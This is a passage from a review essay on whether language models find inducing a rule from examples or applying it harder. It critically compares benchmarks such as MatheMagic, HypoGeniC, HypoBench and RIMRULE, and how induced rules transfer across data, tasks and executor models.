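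With SolverLearner, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 100% on every task, and GPT-3.5 did so on most of them. When the models had the true rule but had to apply it themselves, they rarely scored 100%, particularly on the unfamiliar versions of a task. Given the same code, a Python interpreter made no mistakes and GPT-3.5 made many.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that language models find applying a rule harder than inducing one, and that their inductive abilities are remarkable. The first conclusion is well supported for these tasks, but the second depends on how little the models had to infer. In 76 + 76 → 174, the last digits add up to twelve and the result ends in 4, so the carry must be worth eight. A single example is therefore enough to identify the base, and the prompt already instructed the model to look for the base. Cheng and colleagues chose tasks on which only one rule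 fits the examples, and they acknowledge that without the hint about the base, the search would become overwhelmingly complex.

The ciphers are somewhat better evidence, because the model had to identify the type of cipher. But two of the three were Morse code and the Caesar cipher, which would have appeared many times in GPT-4's training data.

### When finding the rule is the harder part

*MatheMagic* points the other way. Its problems come from nine kinds of altered arithmetic, such as swapping the meanings of + and ×, reversing the digits of every number, or adding a fixed constant to each result. Most of the models did better with the rule and no examples than with 512 examples and no rule. For Qwen2.5 72B, the scores were 81.7% and 51.3%. (GPT-5, as the first section mentioned, was an exception.)

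The comparison overstates how well Qwen learns from examples. In about a fifth of the problems, the altered rule happens to give the ordinary answer, as when 2 + 2 becomes 2 × 2, so a model that ignored the examples would still get those right. Without those problems, Qwen's score from examples falls to 44.1%, while its score from the stated rule doesn't change.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers looked at the explanations behind wrong answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash turned each explanation into a Python function, which they ran on the examples and on the question. These are percentages of the wrong answers only:

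| Model | Examples shown | Stated rule fits the examples | Stated rule gives the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 92.6 | 97.9 |
| | 8 | 19.7 | 98.3 |
| | 64 | 1.2 | 99.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1 | 49.3 | 97.3 |
| | 8 | 6.6 | 85.0 |
| | 64 | 3.1 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 31.3 | 92.4 |
| | 8 | 3.5 | 79.4 |
| | 64 | 4.3 | 75.0 |

The column headings here are an interpretation. The first measure probably records whether the stated rule fits the examples. The paper describes it as whether the stated rule matches the true one, but that can't be right, because at least 90% of GPT-5's wrong answers in the first row would then have come from applying the true rule correctly, which would have given right answers.

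On this reading of the table, wrong answers with one example often came from a reasonable rule that wasn't the intended one. With eight or more examples, the models mostly stated rules that contradicted examples in the prompt, and then followed those rules consistently. The high figures for following them are a little inflated, because many explanations contained no clear rule, and when the researchers checked Gemini's functions by hand, they accepted a function for such an explanation if it reproduced the model's answer.

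Stating the rule in the prompt gives cleaner evidence, especially when the results are split by rule. With 512 examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5 72B scored as follows:

| Altered rule | Examples only | Examples and the stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the first number with a trigonometric value | 30.7% | 99.6% |
| Reverse the digits | 24.9% | 85.3% |
| Convert the result to another base | 36.0% | 43.6% |

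For the first two, nearly all the difficulty was in finding the rule. But with a changed base, Qwen failed more than half the time even when the prompt stated which base to use.

Some of the difficulty in finding these rules comes from what the model already knows. Qwen2.5 72B got about 29% right from eight examples when + stood for another operation, but 96.4% right when a meaningless capital letter stood for the operation instead. The two mappings are equally complex, but with + the model has to give up the usual meaning of a very familiar symbol.

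### Why the studies disagree

The two studies roughly agree on the one kind of rule they both tested, arithmetic in an unfamiliar base. Models found it hard to carry out in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and knowing the base helped Qwen only a little in *MatheMagic*. The studies disagree mostly about the other rules, and several differences in design could explain why.

*MatheMagic* gave models far more possible rules to search through than Cheng and colleagues' addition prompt did. Its prompt specified only that mathematical notation had changed, and the change could be any of nine kinds, each with its own settings. The addition prompt specified the kind of rule and left one number to find.

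Rules were also easier to apply in *MatheMagic*. Most problems have a single operation, most rules add one simple step, and the standard prompt asked the model to write out its working. Cheng and colleagues deliberately left out step-by-step prompting because they regard it as a way to improve execution. Including it might well have narrowed the gap they found.

Qiu and colleagues gave the proposer another kind of advantage over the executor. GPT-4 could write up to 15 rules per task, and a program checked each one and reported the errors. The executor got one unchecked attempt per item. A fair comparison of proposing and applying rules would have provided the same help for both tasks, or no help for either.

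GPT-5's better score from examples suggests that stronger models lose less when they have to find the rule themselves. But Qwen2.5 72B is newer than the GPT-4 that Cheng and colleagues tested and had much more trouble finding rules, so release dates can't explain the disagreement.

Whether inducing a rule or executing it is harder for a language model therefore depends on the task. Execution will look weak if the rule has only one unknown number but requires a laborious calculation, and induction will look weak if the rule is easy to carry out but hard to think of. Cheng and colleagues are more careful about this than their headline suggests, since they say they are asking which step accounts for the lost accuracy, not ranking the two abilities.

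### Larger executors

If execution is the bottleneck, a larger executor should help. Tan and colleagues paired four sizes of Qwen3 as proposer with three sizes as executor on StrategyBench. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Proposer | 1.7B executor | 4B executor | 8B executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 14.5 | 18.5 | 15.9 |
| 4B | 13.3 | 19.4 | 15.0 |
| 8B | 14.6 | 20.9 | 17.7 |
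| 14B | 13.2 | 20.8 | 16.7 |

Replacing a 1.7B executor with a 4B one raised the score by 4 to 8 points, but moving from 4B to 8B lowered it by 3 to 4 points. With the same executor, changing the proposer never changed the score by more than 3 points, even though the largest proposer has eight times as many parameters as the smallest.

The 4B model is the best executor with all four proposers, so the grid doesn't really support Tan and colleagues' conclusion that a rule's usefulness depends on a good match between proposer and executor. If matching mattered, the best executor would change with the proposer. More likely, something about the 8B model's answers lowered its score. The scores discussed earlier suggest that formatting had a large effect on this benchmark, and an 8B model that writes longer answers than the scoring expects would lose points even if it understood every rule.

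The grid also cannot show how many errors the executor caused, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. They had collected thousands of rules that were known to help, and could have given each executor one of those. If the 8B model had still done worse than the 4B model, poor proposers could not have been the reason.

### Acting on a rule in a game

Applying a rule often takes several steps. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (a different group from the Zheng and colleagues who studied step-by-step reasoning) built *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) to test whether models can do this. In its text games, a warrior must defeat a guardian, and a hidden rule determines what the warrior has to do based on the guardian's class and role. In half of the eight tasks, the rule determines which weapon the warrior needs. For example, a ranger might add 2 to the weapon's required size and a berserker 1, so a guardian who is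 both requires a weapon of size 3. In the other half, the rule adds steps to the journey, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon.

The demonstrations always contain enough information to identify the rule. A model can also succeed by trying everything, so the score rewards doing it quickly. If there are n possibilities and the model succeeds on attempt t, it gets

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

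With five possible weapons, success on the first attempt scores 1, on the second 0.375 and on the fifth nothing. Failure also scores nothing.

Across six models and eight tasks, models tended to score higher in the game when they stated the rule better, with a rank correlation of 0.54 (1 would mean the same order on both). For the seven human participants, the correlation was 0.85. For the models, it was 0.72 on the weapon tasks and 0.36 (not statistically significant) on the tasks with hidden steps. Even the stronger correlations don't show that the models acted on the rules they stated, because capable models tend to do well at both, and so does any model on an easy task.

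Two models were exceptions. On a weapon task in which one role overrides the usual rule, Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 0.60 in the game and zero for stating the rule, much like the models in MIRAGE that answered correctly without the rule. GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite pattern on a task where the guardian's class determines an extra action and the role determines when to perform it. It scored 0.42 out of 1 for stating the rule and 0.03 in the game. Some of that 0.42 may be credit for partly correct rules, but people scored 0.57 both for stating the rule and in the game.

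Zheng and colleagues also asked two models directly for the right weapon or steps, to measure how much having to act in the game lowered their scores. GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy on these questions was higher than its game score by 0.10 on the weapon tasks and by 0.27 on the tasks with hidden steps. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on the questions was 0.20 higher than its game score on the weapon tasks but 0.11 lower on the tasks with hidden steps.

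The losses are probably real. A model that acted on its direct answer would score at least as well in the game, because a correct first attempt earns full marks and later attempts can only add to the total. Qwen's gain is less impressive for the same reason, since it could retry in the game but not when asked directly. Not every loss is a failure to apply the rule, though, as people who knew the rule also lost points by mistyping names or walking to the wrong place.

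Better induction can fix only some of these failures. When Qwen3.5-27B used Qiu and colleagues' refinement method, its score on one weapon task rose from 0.42 to 0.87. Much of its difficulty on that task was therefore in finding the rule. None of the four methods that Zheng and colleagues tried reliably improved performance on the tasks with hidden steps.

### Naming one rule and answering by another

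A model can also name the right rule, be able to follow it, and still answer some other way. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, found this in vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text. In one test, each image shows an object with the name of a different object written across it. The model picks from 16 options, and either object is a defensible answer. Five solved examples show whether to go by the pictured object or the written word. If the answers in the examples always match the written word, the rule is to follow the text.

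When the researchers asked the models to explain the examples, they named this rule in 74–100% of their explanations. Their answers were another matter. The table shows how often they chose the written word, as a percentage of the answers that named either object:

| Model | No guidance | Five examples that follow the text | An instruction to follow the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.8 | 6.5 | 99.6 |
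| Gemma 4 12B | 6.6 | 39.1 | 98.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 43.3 | 35.6 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 2.5 | 98.5 |

Three of the four models chose the written word less often after seeing the examples than before. In the last column, the prompt supplied the true rule by telling the models to choose the written word. All four could read the word and chose it almost every time, which rules out bad execution as the explanation. Gemma 4 12B did something similar with pairs of images placed one above the other. It named the rule in most of its explanations, but it chose the bottom image over 90% of the time, whether the examples favoured the top or the bottom.

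Gavrikov and colleagues distinguish misapplying a correct rule from two other failures, in which the models had no rule to apply. In some tests the models never saw the feature that the rule depended on, so they couldn't have found the rule. In others they described both objects but didn't work out what distinguished the right one, and fell back on something like "the most prominent object".

It is less certain whether the models had already found the text rule when they answered. They had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The request for an explanation revealed that a general rule existed and let them describe each example at length before stating the rule. They may have found it only when asked for it, as GPT-4 may have done in Sherburn and colleagues' classification tests. Having a model state the rule and then answer in the same response would help to settle this,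 because the rule would then be in its context, as it was when the instruction worked.

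## How well induced rules work on new data, tasks and models

Most of the results so far come from new cases of the same kind as the examples. A rule is more valuable if it still works when something changes. Suppose a model has read labelled reviews of Chicago hotels and written a rule for telling fake reviews from genuine ones. Somebody could then try the rule on:

- unseen items of the same task, such as other reviews from the same collection
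- larger inputs, such as reviews ten times as long
- another dataset for the same question, such as reviews of New York hotels from a different website
- a different task, such as spotting fake news stories
- a different executor, so that one model applies a rule that another model wrote.

In all five cases the rule stays the same. Researchers also test whether a model that has practised writing rules gets better at writing them for unfamiliar tasks. In these tests the model sees new examples and writes a new rule each time, so success shows that its skill at writing rules transfers. It isn't evidence that any particular rule works in more than one setting.

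### Unseen items and larger inputs

*Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests induced rules on unseen items using a simple made-up task about shoe sales. Each input describes a customer's age, height, gender, hat, shirt and bag, and the label is the colour of the shoes they buy, which always matches their shirt. Claude 2.1, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo all found this rule and used it to label 98–100% of unseen customers correctly. Direct prediction, without a written rule, was correct for 49–79%, but it used only three examples, while the rule-writing method used up to 200.

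The Occam bound covers only this kind of transfer, because it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the examples. Larger inputs break that assumption. For instance, "the third item" and "the last item" both fit the examples [4, 9, 2] → 2 and [7, 1, 5] → 5. The two rules give the same answer on every list of three items, but usually give different answers on a list of five.

Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on larger inputs without changing the examples in the prompt. They used the true programs to generate longer lists for the list puzzles, and made larger grids for MiniARC. Direct prediction did much worse on the larger inputs, but performance generally fell less when a Python interpreter applied rules from iterative refinement.

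MiniARC was a partial exception. The share of puzzles solved completely held up no better with rules than with direct prediction, and direct prediction still got more individual grids right, although its lead shrank. The smaller lead is weak evidence for rules, because they had already done much worse than direct prediction on the original grids, so their accuracy had less room to fall.

The result on lists is more convincing, but some of the advantage probably comes from the interpreter, which runs a rule without error however long the answer is. A model that predicts directly has to write every number itself. If it gets each number right 98% of the time, independently, it will get 90% of five-number answers right but only 67% of twenty-number answers.

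Larger inputs can also leave the right answer undefined. Qiu and colleagues didn't test longer commands on MiniSCAN because its 14 examples might allow several readings of a long command. An answer marked wrong on such a command wouldn't show that the model had failed to find the rule.

### Another dataset for the same question

The shoe task was a check on HypoGeniC, a method that Zhou, Liu and colleagues designed for questions without a tidy answer, such as which reviews are fake or which of two headlines gets more clicks. It works through the labelled examples one at a time:

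1. The model writes some initial rules from a few examples.
2. For each further example, the model predicts the label with each of the best rules so far, and the method updates those rules' scores.
3. If enough of these rules get the example wrong, it goes into a pool. Once the pool holds ten examples, the model writes new rules from them, and the method keeps the rules with the highest scores (3 or 20 of them, depending on the setting).

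A rule's score is

score = (share of examples it got right) + α√(log t / n)

where n is the number of examples the rule has been tried on, t is the number of training examples processed so far, and α sets how much the second term counts. That term is large for a rule with few trials, so a new rule gets a chance to prove itself.

In the main experiment, the examples were genuine and fake reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. The researchers then used reviews from four cities and different websites. They compared the rules with direct prediction from three examples and with two smaller models, RoBERTa and Llama 2 7B, that they had fine-tuned on 200 labelled reviews. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

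| Method | Chicago reviews | Reviews from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 88.7 | 78.7 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 84.0 | 73.0 |
| Claude 2.1, rules | 75.3 | 74.7 |
| Claude 2.1, three examples | 51.0 | 41.7 |
| Mixtral, rules | 68.0 | 64.7 |
| Mixtral, three examples | 56.3 | 49.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, rules | 60.7 | 60.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, three examples | 55.0 | 52.0 |

Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy with rules rose by 1.7 to 4.7 points on the new reviews, but they measured the rise from lower starting scores than those in the middle column, which are the best across several settings. Compared with those best scores, accuracy did not rise. The true change is probably between these two results. In either case, the rules held up much better than the fine-tuned models, which lost 10 and 11 points.

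The rules held up better on the new reviews, but fine-tuned Llama 2 was still the most accurate. If this test had 300 items like the others, Claude's lead over RoBERTa amounts to five reviews. Direct prediction did about as well as guessing, so the rules' average lead of 19 points over it is less impressive than it sounds.

*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025; a different Liu from the HELP and HURT study) made a broader comparison. It covers seven real questions: the ones about reviews, headlines and tweets, plus AI-written stories, persuasive arguments, signs of stress and highly cited papers. Each question has source data and shifted data from another source or domain. The next table averages the published accuracies over GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, except in the last row, which is for a single, much smaller model.

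| Method | Source data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| No examples and no rules | 62.7 | 62.9 |
| Direct prediction from a few examples | 66.2 | 68.5 |
| Rules written in one step | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| Iterative refinement | 66.2 | 67.5 |
| HypoGeniC | 70.1 | 72.8 |
| HypoGeniC with published research | 74.1 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 84.7 | 77.3 |

Only the fine-tuned model did worse on the shifted data. Direct prediction improved by about as much as HypoGeniC's rules, which were about four points more accurate on both kinds of data. The rules were therefore no more robust to the shift than direct prediction.

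The methods that learn rules from data did not all beat direct prediction in Liu and colleagues' results, although their paper says they did. On shifted data, one-step rules and iterative refinement averaged about a point below direct prediction. Llama 3.1 70B scored 72.5% when given a few examples, and only the version of HypoGeniC that also used published research did better with that model. With Qwen2.5, however, HypoGeniC scored 77.8%, almost nine points above direct prediction and about level with the fine-tuned model.

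It is also hard to know how much of a rule came from the examples. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024) criticises studies such as HypoGeniC for not separating what a model learned from the examples from what it already knew. HypoBench partly addresses this by including rules written from the task description alone. On shifted data, these rules averaged 62.9%, the same as using no rules. So the examples mattered, though perhaps only by helping the model choose among ideas it already had. Some of the published research may also have studied the same data that the benchmark uses, which raises a further doubt.

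ExperiGen, a newer method of this kind from *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), found more valid hypotheses than HypoGeniC at every dataset size in the paper's comparison. It requires new hypotheses to differ from earlier ones, which keeps it from returning to the same common explanations.

### A rule that works only in Chicago

Reviews of Chicago hotels illustrate how a rule can fail on new data. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (Qu, Guo and Wang, 2025) trained a simple word-counting classifier on 1,600 of these reviews and found that the word "Chicago" was one of the most reliable signs of a fake. The paper's explanation is that people who write fake reviews tend to give the hotel's full name, including the city.

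To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that "Chicago" appears in 60% of the fake reviews and 20% of the genuine ones, and that there are equally many of each. The rule "a review that mentions Chicago is fake" would then correctly classify 60% of the fake reviews and 80% of the genuine ones, or 70% overall. In a collection of New York reviews, also half fake, almost none would mention Chicago. The rule would label nearly all of them genuine and be right about half the time, no better than chance.

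More reviews of Chicago hotels wouldn't have helped. If reviewers mention no city but Chicago, the rules "says 'Chicago'" and "names the hotel's city" make the same prediction for every review, so the data can't rule out one without the other. A held-out test on Chicago reviews can't distinguish them either. A few labelled reviews of New York hotels could, because "names the hotel's city" would still pick out some of the fake ones.

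Qu and colleagues looked for broader rules by giving four language models the 30 most reliable words and asking what patterns explained them. The models produced nine descriptions, including that genuine reviews mention local landmarks and that deceptive ones dwell on luxury. The researchers scored each review on each description by asking the open model Gemma 7B to write a hotel review that fitted the description, then measuring the probability Gemma assigned to the actual review as a continuation. A classifier trained on these nine scores for the Chicago reviews did better on reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles than one trained on words.

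This supports the idea that broader rules generalise better. However, the probability of a whole review depends heavily on its length and style, regardless of the prompt, so some of the advantage may come from length and style instead of from the nine descriptions.

On the original Chicago reviews, the word classifier did far better than language models with the nine descriptions in their prompts. Its F1 score (which combines the share of fakes a method catches with the share of reviews it flags that are really fake) was 0.88, while the language models scored between 0.41 and 0.66. A narrow rule can work best on its own source because it uses details that no other source shares.

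### Recovering a planted rule

Nobody knows the true rules behind fake reviews or popular tweets, so accuracy on those questions can't show how close a model came to them. HypoBench therefore also includes artificial questions built on known rules. In one, the model is given descriptions of students and has to work out who gets into a college. The easiest rule is that students with an A in maths get in. Harder versions combine several conditions, flip some labels at random or add irrelevant facts.

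The score is looser than rule recovery as defined earlier:

discovery rate = (share of the true features found) × (how correct the stated relationships are, from 0 to 1)

Suppose a rule depends on four features and the model finds three of them. If the relationships it gives for those three score 0.6 on average, the discovery rate is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, or 45%.

With one feature and clean labels, HypoGeniC's discovery rate was 93.8% using the DeepSeek model and 75.0% using GPT-4o-mini. Random errors in the labels lowered the DeepSeek model's rate to 40.0%, and irrelevant facts lowered it to 38.3%. Combining two conditions did not lower the discovery rate, and Llama's rate was 100%. But when the planted rule was a decision tree four levels deep, the best rate was 38.8%.

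The models also did worse when the rule contradicted common sense, such as one that admitted students with an F in maths. Most could still find a simple rule of this kind, but the average score fell below 15% as the rules became more complex. A plausible rule is easier to guess, so a good score on ordinary questions may partly reflect the models' prior knowledge of which rules are likely.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had all the training data in its prompt and wrote 20 rules for each of 11 datasets. It found 99% of the true features, but its discovery rate was only 52%, because it often got the relationships wrong. On college admissions it scored 100% with two levels, 45% with three and 25% with four. The 99% is less impressive than it looks because the measure doesn't penalise naming features that don't matter, and with 20 rules o3 could name almost every feature, as the models in the HELP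 and HURT study did.

A rule with the right features and the wrong relationship is especially likely to fail on new data. Suppose a college admits students who have both an A in maths and a publication, and a model writes only "students with an A in maths get in". If nearly every applicant with an A in the source data also has a publication, the shorter rule will be almost perfectly accurate there. At another school, where few applicants with an A have a publication, it will admit far too many people.

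### Different tasks

A rule induced for one task seldom makes sense for another. For example, the rule "the smallest item" can't help decide whether a film review is positive. The closest thing to a test of whether rules transfer between tasks comes from agents that call software tools, where a rule about using one tool may also apply to others.

*RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) learns such rules from an agent's failures. In one case, the agent had to count the letters in the first name of a medieval ruler's maternal grandfather. It asked a genealogy tool for the grandfather directly and got an error. A language model compared this attempt with the correct one and wrote a rule that if a question involves a specific family relationship, the agent should first look up the people in between, one at a time. The method keeps a rule only if it improves the agent's attempt at the query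 it came from.

RIMRULE then shortens the collection. If n is the number of failures and k is how many of them the rules correct, it looks for the set of rules with the lowest

cost = α × (total length of the rules) − [k ln(k/n) + (n − k) ln(1 − k/n)]

where α now sets the price of length. With 100 failures, the part in square brackets adds 50 to the cost if the rules correct 80 of them and 61 if they correct 70, so a rule that fixes ten failures is worth keeping unless it is very long. Oddly, the formula is symmetrical. Going from 30 corrections to 20 lowers the cost, and correcting nothing would be ideal. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that last case and say it doesn't arise in practice, because the search starts from rules that already work well.

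The table gives the percentage accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B on two benchmarks. The "random" columns give results on an ordinary held-out test, and the "new tools" columns give results only on queries whose tools never appeared in training.

| Help given to the model | ToolHop: random | ToolHop: new tools | BFCL: random | BFCL: new tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 35.1 | 50.1 | 45.0 |
| Similar solved examples | 29.9 | 37.9 | 54.5 | 46.6 |
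| Rules | 31.1 | 43.1 | 56.6 | 48.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 43.8 | 38.5 | 65.0 | 58.7 |
| Fine-tuning and rules | 50.0 | 45.1 | 68.6 | 62.7 |

The rules helped with new tools, and by more than solved examples did. On ToolHop, fine-tuning raised accuracy by 17 points on random queries but by only three on queries with new tools. The rules did better on the latter, but only by about two queries out of 51. On BFCL, fine-tuning worked almost as well with new tools as on random queries. Combining the rules with fine-tuning did best in every column, which suggests that the two correct partly different mistakes.

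StrategyBench tests whether skill at writing rules carries over to other tasks. Its test sets include one with new questions from the subtasks used in training, one with tasks that differ from the training data in source, format or required ability, and one from BIG-Bench Hard. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the helpful rules they had collected from Gemini 3 Flash, then had the fine-tuned model write new rules from examples in each test set.

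After fine-tuning, the executor's consistency over three attempts at each question rose from 59.6% to 70.1% on the familiar subtasks, from 59.7% to 62.9% on the different tasks and from 51.9% to 66.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. Accuracy fell slightly, so the gain in consistency came mostly from repeating the same wrong answers.

Fine-tuning also raised the share of the proposer's outputs with a complete rule in the required format, from 6.7% to 62.1% on the familiar subtasks. Surprisingly, this didn't raise accuracy. Perhaps the proposer had learned to write text that resembled Gemini's rules without getting better at finding rules. Training did carry over to new forms of rule in the HELP and HURT study, but StrategyBench's tasks have much less in common.

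Wang and colleagues, whose work on StrategyBench was described earlier, try to go further with a method called CoDI. According to Tan and colleagues, CoDI builds on the fine-tuned proposer and leaves the answering model unchanged, so any improvement must come from what the proposer writes. The method starts at a disadvantage, because in Wang and colleagues' own comparison, stating a rule first was usually less accurate than predicting directly.

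### Different executors

Gao and colleagues also tried the same rules with different models. They learned one set from the failures of Llama 3.2 3B and another from those of GPT-4o. Each cell below gives accuracy with no rules, with the Llama rules and with the GPT-4o rules, on the random queries:

| Executor | ToolHop: none / Llama / GPT-4o | BFCL: none / Llama / GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.5 / 31.1 / 31.3 | 50.1 / 56.6 / 52.4 |
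| GPT-4o | 58.1 / 57.4 / 60.3 | 71.6 / 75.6 / 76.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.8 / 76.7 / 77.4 | 75.8 / 77.5 / 77.7 |
| o1-mini | 53.2 / 57.4 / 56.1 | 75.6 / 77.6 / 77.9 |

Rules learned from another model's failures helped in 11 of 12 cases, though the gains were small. Three points on ToolHop's 70 random queries is only two queries. The exception was GPT-4o with the Llama rules on ToolHop. Rules from a very small model's failures helped o1-mini about as much as rules from GPT-4o's failures. That would make sense if many of the rules describe how the tools work, which is the same for every model.

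HypoGeniC's rules also worked with other executors. On the Chicago reviews, rules written by GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 57.3% accuracy when it applied them itself and 75.3% when Claude 2.1 did. Accuracy depended more on the executor than on the proposer, as it had in StrategyBench's grid of Qwen3 models. Averaged over the three proposers, it ranged from 58% with GPT-3.5 Turbo as executor to 71% with Claude, while the choice of proposer changed accuracy by only about two points when averaged over the three executors.

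HypoBench's results are less encouraging. This table shows results on shifted data for the version of HypoGeniC that also uses published research. Each row is a proposer and each column an executor, except the last row, which shows how well each executor did when it predicted directly from a few examples.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from GPT-4o-mini | 75.3 | 69.0 | 64.5 | 67.9 |
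| Rules from Qwen2.5 | 64.7 | 78.0 | 68.3 | 74.4 |
| Rules from Llama 3.1 | 66.1 | 74.8 | 76.2 | 72.6 |
| Rules from DeepSeek-R1 | 65.7 | 75.0 | 72.4 | 74.9 |
| Direct prediction | 65.7 | 68.9 | 72.5 | 66.9 |

Every executor did best, or nearly best, with its own rules, and scored six or seven points lower on average with another model's. Liu and colleagues conclude that rules generalise well among Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek, where the loss was only 3.4 points. Other models' rules usually beat direct prediction for Qwen and DeepSeek, by up to about seven points. But GPT-4o-mini gained essentially nothing from them, and Llama did worse with all three sets than with a few examples.

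One likely reason is that HypoGeniC scores a rule by how well the model predicts with it, so it keeps rules that work under that particular model's interpretation. "Persuasive arguments establish the author's expertise" is open to interpretation, and another model may apply it differently. Rules for tools leave less room for such differences. Testing candidate rules on several models and keeping those that work for all of them would probably make the rules easier to share, though they might suit any single model slightly less well.

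### When direct prediction or fine-tuning is better

Fine-tuning is hard to beat when there are plenty of labels, new cases will come from the same source, and nobody needs to read the rule. On HypoBench's source data, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.7%, while the best set of rules scored 76.0%, even when used with a model nine times as large. On the Chicago reviews, even counting words did better than a language model with rules.

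However, fine-tuning needs enough data for the question. In the HypoGeniC experiments, RoBERTa and Llama 2 fine-tuned on 200 labelled pairs of headlines or tweets did no better than guessing, while the rules reached 60–64% accuracy. With 1,000 pairs, both fine-tuned models got 60% on headlines, but on tweets RoBERTa got 62% and Llama 2 only 51%. The rules' scores are again the best of several settings, and a single fixed setting gave about 58% on headlines. So for hard questions with a few hundred labels, rules have a modest advantage that more data can remove.

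Direct prediction makes more sense when a strong model can already answer from the examples, or when the pattern is hard to put into words, as in some of the grid puzzles. It is also less work when there are few queries. HypoGeniC's experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo each took an hour and a half on average, although they cost only about two dollars. Finding a rule is easier to justify when an exact one is likely to exist and a program can apply it, as in the tasks that LLM-PV solved.

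For data from a new source, the safest course is to label some of it and compare the alternatives on it. The fine-tuned models that lost 10 points or so in these studies were often still the most accurate, so a change of source doesn't necessarily make a rule the better choice. A hundred labelled cases are enough to expose a rule like the one about Chicago, but not to choose between methods with similar accuracy, because an accuracy of 75% on 100 cases is uncertain by about eight points either way.
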